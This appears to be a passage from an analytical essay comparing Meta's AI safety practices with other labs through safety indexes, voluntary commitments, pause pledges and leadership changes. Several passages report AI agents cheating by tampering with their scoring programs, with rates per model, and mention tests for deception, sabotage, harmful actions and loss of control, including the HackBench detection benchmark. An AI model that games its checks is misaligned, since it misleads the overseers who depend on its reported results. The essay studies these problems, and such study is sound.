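| Seoul, 2024 | Governments and companies | Nobody | No | Accepted |
| EU code, 2025 | Experts convened by the EU | AI Office | Yes | Refused |
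| US model testing | US government | Government testers | No | Not agreed by June 2026 |
| White House accord, 2026 | US government and companies | Auditor the company hires | No | Accepted |

Delay might have mattered more to Meta than expense when it refused to sign the EU code, since outside evaluations take time and the company was trying to catch up with its rivals in 2025. Expense is unlikely to be the reason, because Meta has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centers, and Pleias, a small French start-up, signed the code.

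Copyright helps explain why Meta refused one chapter of the EU code, but not why it turned down xAI's compromise or held out against federal testing, which is unrelated to copyright. Dislike of European regulators fits Meta's refusal of the code and its complaints about Brussels, but does not explain why Meta was also the last major developer to hold out against testing by the US government.

Until September 2026, Meta accepted commitments when it could judge for itself whether it had kept them, and resisted them when a government body would examine its models or measures. This distinction fits Meta's choices better than the code's legal force does, since the Act binds Meta whether or not it signs the code, and the US testing agreements are voluntary. In both cases, Meta avoided giving officials a regular view of its work, which would have given them the chance to disagree with Meta's own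 assessment.

The accord only partly breaks the pattern, because Meta will hire its own auditor. Meta may have changed its mind about outside commitments. By September 2026 its lab had new leaders, the company had to explain a breach, and a $17.1 billion settlement had already forced it to accept an independent auditor for its social networks. Refusing the president at a public ceremony would also have hurt the company. The accord would have some of the strength of the code Meta turned down if the auditor had full access to the models and permission to publish its conclusions.

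## How Meta compares with other labs, and whether beliefs explain it

Meta prefers to judge its own safety work, which makes outside comparisons more useful. The broadest is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute has published four times since late 2024. In the July 2026 edition, Meta ranked fourth of nine companies, well behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### How the index works

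Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous abilities or pays people who report safety flaws, and sorted them into six domains. They used public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains that matched their expertise. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

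The reviewers graded against an absolute standard, so every company could have earned an A. None did better than a C+.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Meta in July 2025 | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D | D- | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | D+ | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D+ | D | F |
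| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | D- | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D | D | D- |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

The grades use evidence up to June 3, 2026, so they cover the April framework and the first Muse Spark, but not the August breach, the release of Muse Spark Open or the White House accord. They describe Meta during the few months when it kept the weights of all its new models private.

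### Meta's grades since 2024

Meta got an F in the first edition (Tom's Guide, *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*), a D in both 2025 editions, and a D+ in July 2026. Its latest score of 1.32 barely cleared the 1.3 cutoff for a D+. Meta also rose from sixth place to fourth, but one of those two places came from xAI falling from fourth to seventh.

Between July 2025 and July 2026, Meta improved in four domains and got worse in one, current harms. A lab that put present dangers ahead of speculative ones should have done best in that domain. One reviewer called Meta "notorious" for failures in children's safety and cited the $375 million verdict in New Mexico. However, the institute had just added indicators for serious incidents and military use of AI to this domain, so some of the drop probably reflects harms that earlier editions did not count. The military indicator is unlikely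 to explain the drop, because Anthropic was the only lab whose military work the reviewers explicitly counted against it.

Meta's best grade was for its safety framework. The reviewers praised the framework for tracing how disasters could happen but thought it inadequate on chemical and biological risks. In risk assessment, they credited Meta with running more tests than before but noted that the tests left out manipulation. No company had run an uplift study on the flagship model the institute examined. Meta had run two for Llama 3 in 2024, so it did less uplift testing on a much more capable model.

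Meta received an F for existential safety, although the reviewers welcomed its having begun to engage with the subject. They found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three labs, which scored higher mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers. Meta had little to show in either area.

### Limits of the index

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and some of the indicators in its index measure agreement with that cause. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and another is whether its leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. A lab with skeptical leaders would lose points on both whatever its safety practices, which makes it harder to use the index to test whether beliefs affect practice.

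The effect is probably small. Both indicators belong to a domain with ten indicators, and that domain counts for a sixth of the overall score. If reviewers weighted indicators equally, the two together could move a company's score by at most

4.3 × (2 ÷ 10) × (1 ÷ 6) ≈ 0.14

while Anthropic leads Meta by 1.34. Leaving out existential safety, the domain skeptics would object to most, barely changes the gap. Anthropic would average about a B- on the other five domains, and Meta about a D+.

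But each reviewer could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. One of the seven reviewers was Stuart Russell, LeCun's opponent in the 2019 debate. The reviewers were also sometimes too harsh. They complained that Meta did not disclose its thresholds, although the April framework includes several numerical limits, such as the 80% refusal rate for dangerous biology questions.

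A bigger problem is that the index rewards disclosure. The institute concedes that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. The five companies that answered its survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) are also the top five in the ranking. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, but answering also gave them a chance to earn credit for work that outsiders could not see.

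### Other ratings

SaferAI's ratings are narrower, because they cover only what companies write in their frameworks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explains that 0% means a framework does not mention a principle and 100% means exemplary measures. In July 2025 SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The fuller study by Stelling and colleagues that December ranked the first four in the same order.

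Meta even came first in one category, identifying risks, where a Future of Life Institute (2025) scoring sheet gave it 33%, against 28% for Anthropic and 27% for OpenAI. Meta scored zero both for explaining why it had left some risks out and for searching for unknown ones. It probably came first because of its detailed accounts of how a model could lead to a disaster.

Meta did much worse when AI Lab Watch (2025) rated what labs actually did. On July 13, 2025, Anthropic had 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5% and xAI 3%. Almost four of Meta's five points came from helping other people's safety research. It got 1% for risk assessment and zero for security, planning, preventing misuse, and sharing information about risks. The zero for preventing misuse seems harsh, since Meta gave away its Llama Guard safety filter, even if criminals could run Meta's models without it.

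Meta's written safety policies therefore looked better than its practice, at least before the Muse models. The policies had not always looked good, however. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had earlier scored them at 48%, compared with 75% for Google DeepMind, which had not yet published a framework. An April 2026 assessment from UC Berkeley, mentioned in eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta followed recommended practices to varying degrees.

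Testing models directly avoids rewarding companies for paperwork. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. It keeps the questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train for them. One test measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it gives no result for any Muse model. Meta reported in April that Muse Spark had little tendency to cheat. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to developers.

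### Whether founders' beliefs predict the ranking

If founders' beliefs drive a lab's safety practice, labs whose founders feared AI should score higher than the rest. The top and bottom of the index fit this pattern. Anthropic, whose founders set out to make AI safe, came first. The French company Mistral came last, and the institute found that its leaders consistently play down the danger from frontier models and sometimes dismiss it.

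The middle of the ranking fits less well, but the overall pattern holds. Four of the nine companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI) have founders who had warned of extreme danger from AI. These four average 1.90, and the other five average 0.77. Of the 126 ways to pick four companies from the nine, only four, including this one, give an average that high, so the pattern is probably not a coincidence.

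The difference in scores could still have another cause. The four companies are wealthy and are American or British. Of the other five, three are Chinese, one is French and one is Meta. Meta, the only American company of the five, scored highest among them, as one would expect if money, American law and pressure from the American press mattered as much as beliefs. Mistral, the French company, is far smaller than Meta, has published no framework and did not answer the survey. Its low score may be due as much to its size as to its leaders.

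xAI is the best evidence against a simple link. Elon Musk warned about AI for years before he founded the company, and he had helped to start OpenAI partly because of those fears. Yet the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure connecting its risk thresholds to decisions about releases. Reviewers also criticized its chatbot, Grok, for producing sexual images of children. Some of the fall to 0.65 may be due to xAI's failure to answer the survey, which it had always answered before. But even in July 2025 it scored only 1.23, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). Meta, with LeCun still its chief scientist, scored 1.06.

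One could reply that Musk fears AI but disagrees with other labs about the remedy. He has said that an AI that seeks the truth above all would be safe, and someone who believed that might see little use in a large safety team. On this view beliefs still matter, but that is harder to test, because almost any practice can then fit some belief.

In Gray Swan's results, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and its Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The founders' beliefs cannot explain that difference, because both models were made under the same leaders. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs. The margins of error are wide, at about three percentage points either way for one Claude model, but not nearly wide enough to account for these gaps.

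Founders' beliefs probably matter most when they shape whom a lab hires and what authority those people get. Anthropic's founders recruited people who wanted to work on safety, and the company has published about five times as much safety research as Meta. Musk's fears about AI did not lead to anything comparable at xAI. If so, a founder's opinion alone is a weak predictor of a lab's practice.

### The retreat from pledges to pause

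Pausing development would set a lab back more than any other safety measure it could promise, so it is a hard test of whether beliefs guide behavior. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause.

Anthropic had promised to pause on its own if necessary, but now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to rivals. According to the reviewers, Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Meta replaced "stop development" with "develop with mitigations". One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", presumably because other labs had treated its framework as the standard. Russell blamed a capabilities race that had become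 "more extreme".

Three of these labs have founders who fear AI, yet the labs moved in the same direction as Meta. This suggests that competition can outweigh beliefs when a safety measure is burdensome enough. It doesn't prove that the beliefs were insincere. Fear of AI can itself be a reason to keep going if a lab's leaders think that pausing alone would give the lead to someone less careful.

Pledges to pause only if rivals do are fragile even if every lab is sincere. If a lab will pause only when three competitors do, and each competitor has an independent 80% chance of pausing, the chance that all three pause is 0.8³, or about 51%. Real labs would also watch one another, so one refusal could quickly lead the others to refuse.

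Leaders' beliefs did show in their later statements. By July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three set the condition that companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms that others could verify. The institute listed no such statement from Meta. So far, Meta differs more clearly from the more worried labs in its research and public positions than in its willingness to stop.

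### Meta before and after

Meta's leadership, its models and the law all changed within about a year, so comparing the company before and after may not isolate the effect of its leaders' beliefs. Wang arrived in mid-2025, and LeCun left at the end of that year. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In April, Meta launched its strongest model so far, kept the weights private and revised its framework.

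A comparison with the other labs already casts doubt on how much the new leaders achieved.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |

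Meta gained no more than Z.ai, and hardly more than Google DeepMind, whose founder still runs it. The institute changed some indicators and at least one reviewer between these editions, so small differences mean little. Still, if replacing a skeptic with someone who fears superintelligence had transformed Meta's safety work, Meta would probably have gained more than labs that kept their leaders.

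If **new leaders** explain the change, Meta should have done more work on loss of control, including work that no law required and no customer wanted. The timing fits, since Meta added loss of control to its framework within a year of Wang's arrival and spent more than 20 pages of its first Muse report on it. But Meta refused to sign the EU code weeks after he arrived, published only one item of extreme-risk research in 2025, and dropped the instruction to stop development. None of that is what one would expect from a leader worried about losing control. Zuckerberg stayed in charge throughout, which may be why the change was uneven.

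**Closed release** gives Meta a reason to invest in filters, monitoring and staged access, which users could remove or ignore if they had the weights. The safeguards on Muse Spark fit this closely. Closed release also explains why Meta did not test what would happen if someone retrained the model, but not why it tested for deception and sabotage, since those tests matter about as much for an open model.

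**Stronger models** should have led Meta to test more as they approached dangerous abilities. Muse Spark's high rating in biology fits this explanation. So do the loss-of-control tests, because a model that cannot finish a long task alone has little chance of escaping human control. The Llama models fit less well, because Meta published much more about the dangers of Llama 3 than about those of Llama 4, its more capable successor.

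If **new laws** explain Meta's safety practice, Meta should have produced the documents they require, close to the deadlines and in similar language. Its whistleblowing rules do borrow a phrase from SB 53, and its definition of frontier AI uses the same computing threshold as that law. Its first framework also appeared just before a deadline, as *Meta Frontier AI Framework* pointed out at the time. The other labs' behavior supports this explanation too. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, although the labs' leaders disagree about AI risk. But xAI was subject to the same laws as Meta and its score fell by almost half, so the laws do not guarantee good practice.

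Legal requirements probably best explain the paperwork, and stronger models probably best explain much of the testing. The case that the new leaders made a difference is strongest for loss of control, but other labs had added similar sections in 2025, so Meta may have been catching up.

### Why one company cannot settle it

Meta's history provides one overall change and at least four possible causes, which isn't enough to work out how much each cause contributed. The causes also affected one another. Zuckerberg brought in Wang to build stronger models. Stronger models gave Meta a commercial reason to keep the weights private, and models that take more computing power to train fall under stricter laws.

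Later events help a little to separate the causes. Between April and July 2026, Meta's leaders and the main laws stayed the same, but Muse Spark became much better at hacking and Meta raised its rating for that danger. This suggests that a model's abilities affect safety practice independently of leaders and laws, although Meta had also opened the model to outside developers, which could have contributed. The leaders were still the same in October, when Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta added safety training but gave up the chance to monitor private copies, so the form of release also affects the safeguards, whoever runs the lab.

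No event isolates the effect of the leaders' beliefs in the same way. Safety work that Meta did without a legal duty or a commercial reason would be useful evidence, but it is hard to find. One apparent example is HackBench, a benchmark that Meta researchers published in October 2026. It tests whether a model can spot cheating in the logs of AI agents that do research. The 169 logs contain an average of 264 commands each, and usually only one command is a cheat. The Chinese news report *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* ("Meta AI launches the HackBench benchmark"; 杨, 2026) reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Claude Opus 5 came first with 64.88 out of 100, and Meta's Muse Wonder came second with 61.47.

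No law required this research, and it could help people supervise agents that act too fast for them to follow. But undetected cheating also spoils the feedback that labs use to train agents, so a lab led by skeptics would want to catch it too, even if only to build a better product.

### What Meta borrowed from other labs

In 2026 Meta had most of the same practices as labs with a safety mission, but it did not have to invent them. Its example therefore doesn't show that a lab would develop these practices without such a mission. Anthropic adopted the first frontier safety policy, an idea from METR, in September 2023. Meta published its own seventeen months later and cited the Seoul commitments in the first lines.

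Meta was borrowing from other labs long before Wang arrived. To train Llama 2, it used people's comparisons of answers, a method developed by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety. The prompts for training Llama Guard came from Anthropic, as did Agentic Misalignment, the test of harmful actions on which Muse Spark did so badly. Before releasing Muse Spark 1.1, Meta interviewed the model about its training, as Anthropic had already done with Claude.

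Meta also contributed ideas of its own, which hint at what it might have done alone. Llama Guard grew out of a familiar problem for social networks, sorting acceptable content from unacceptable. LlamaFirewall and CyberSecEval came from computer security. Without safety-motivated labs, companies would probably still have built content filters and hacking tests, since they need them to sell products, but they might not have developed risk thresholds, preparedness reports or tests for loss of control.

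Other people could have filled some of that gap. Aviation and nuclear power had formal safety cases long before AI labs did, and governments might have demanded them from AI companies after the first serious accident. It is also uncertain whether such a world would be more dangerous. OpenAI's success with ChatGPT helped start the race that Meta joined. Without that success, Meta might have built weaker models and had less need for the safety practices it borrowed.
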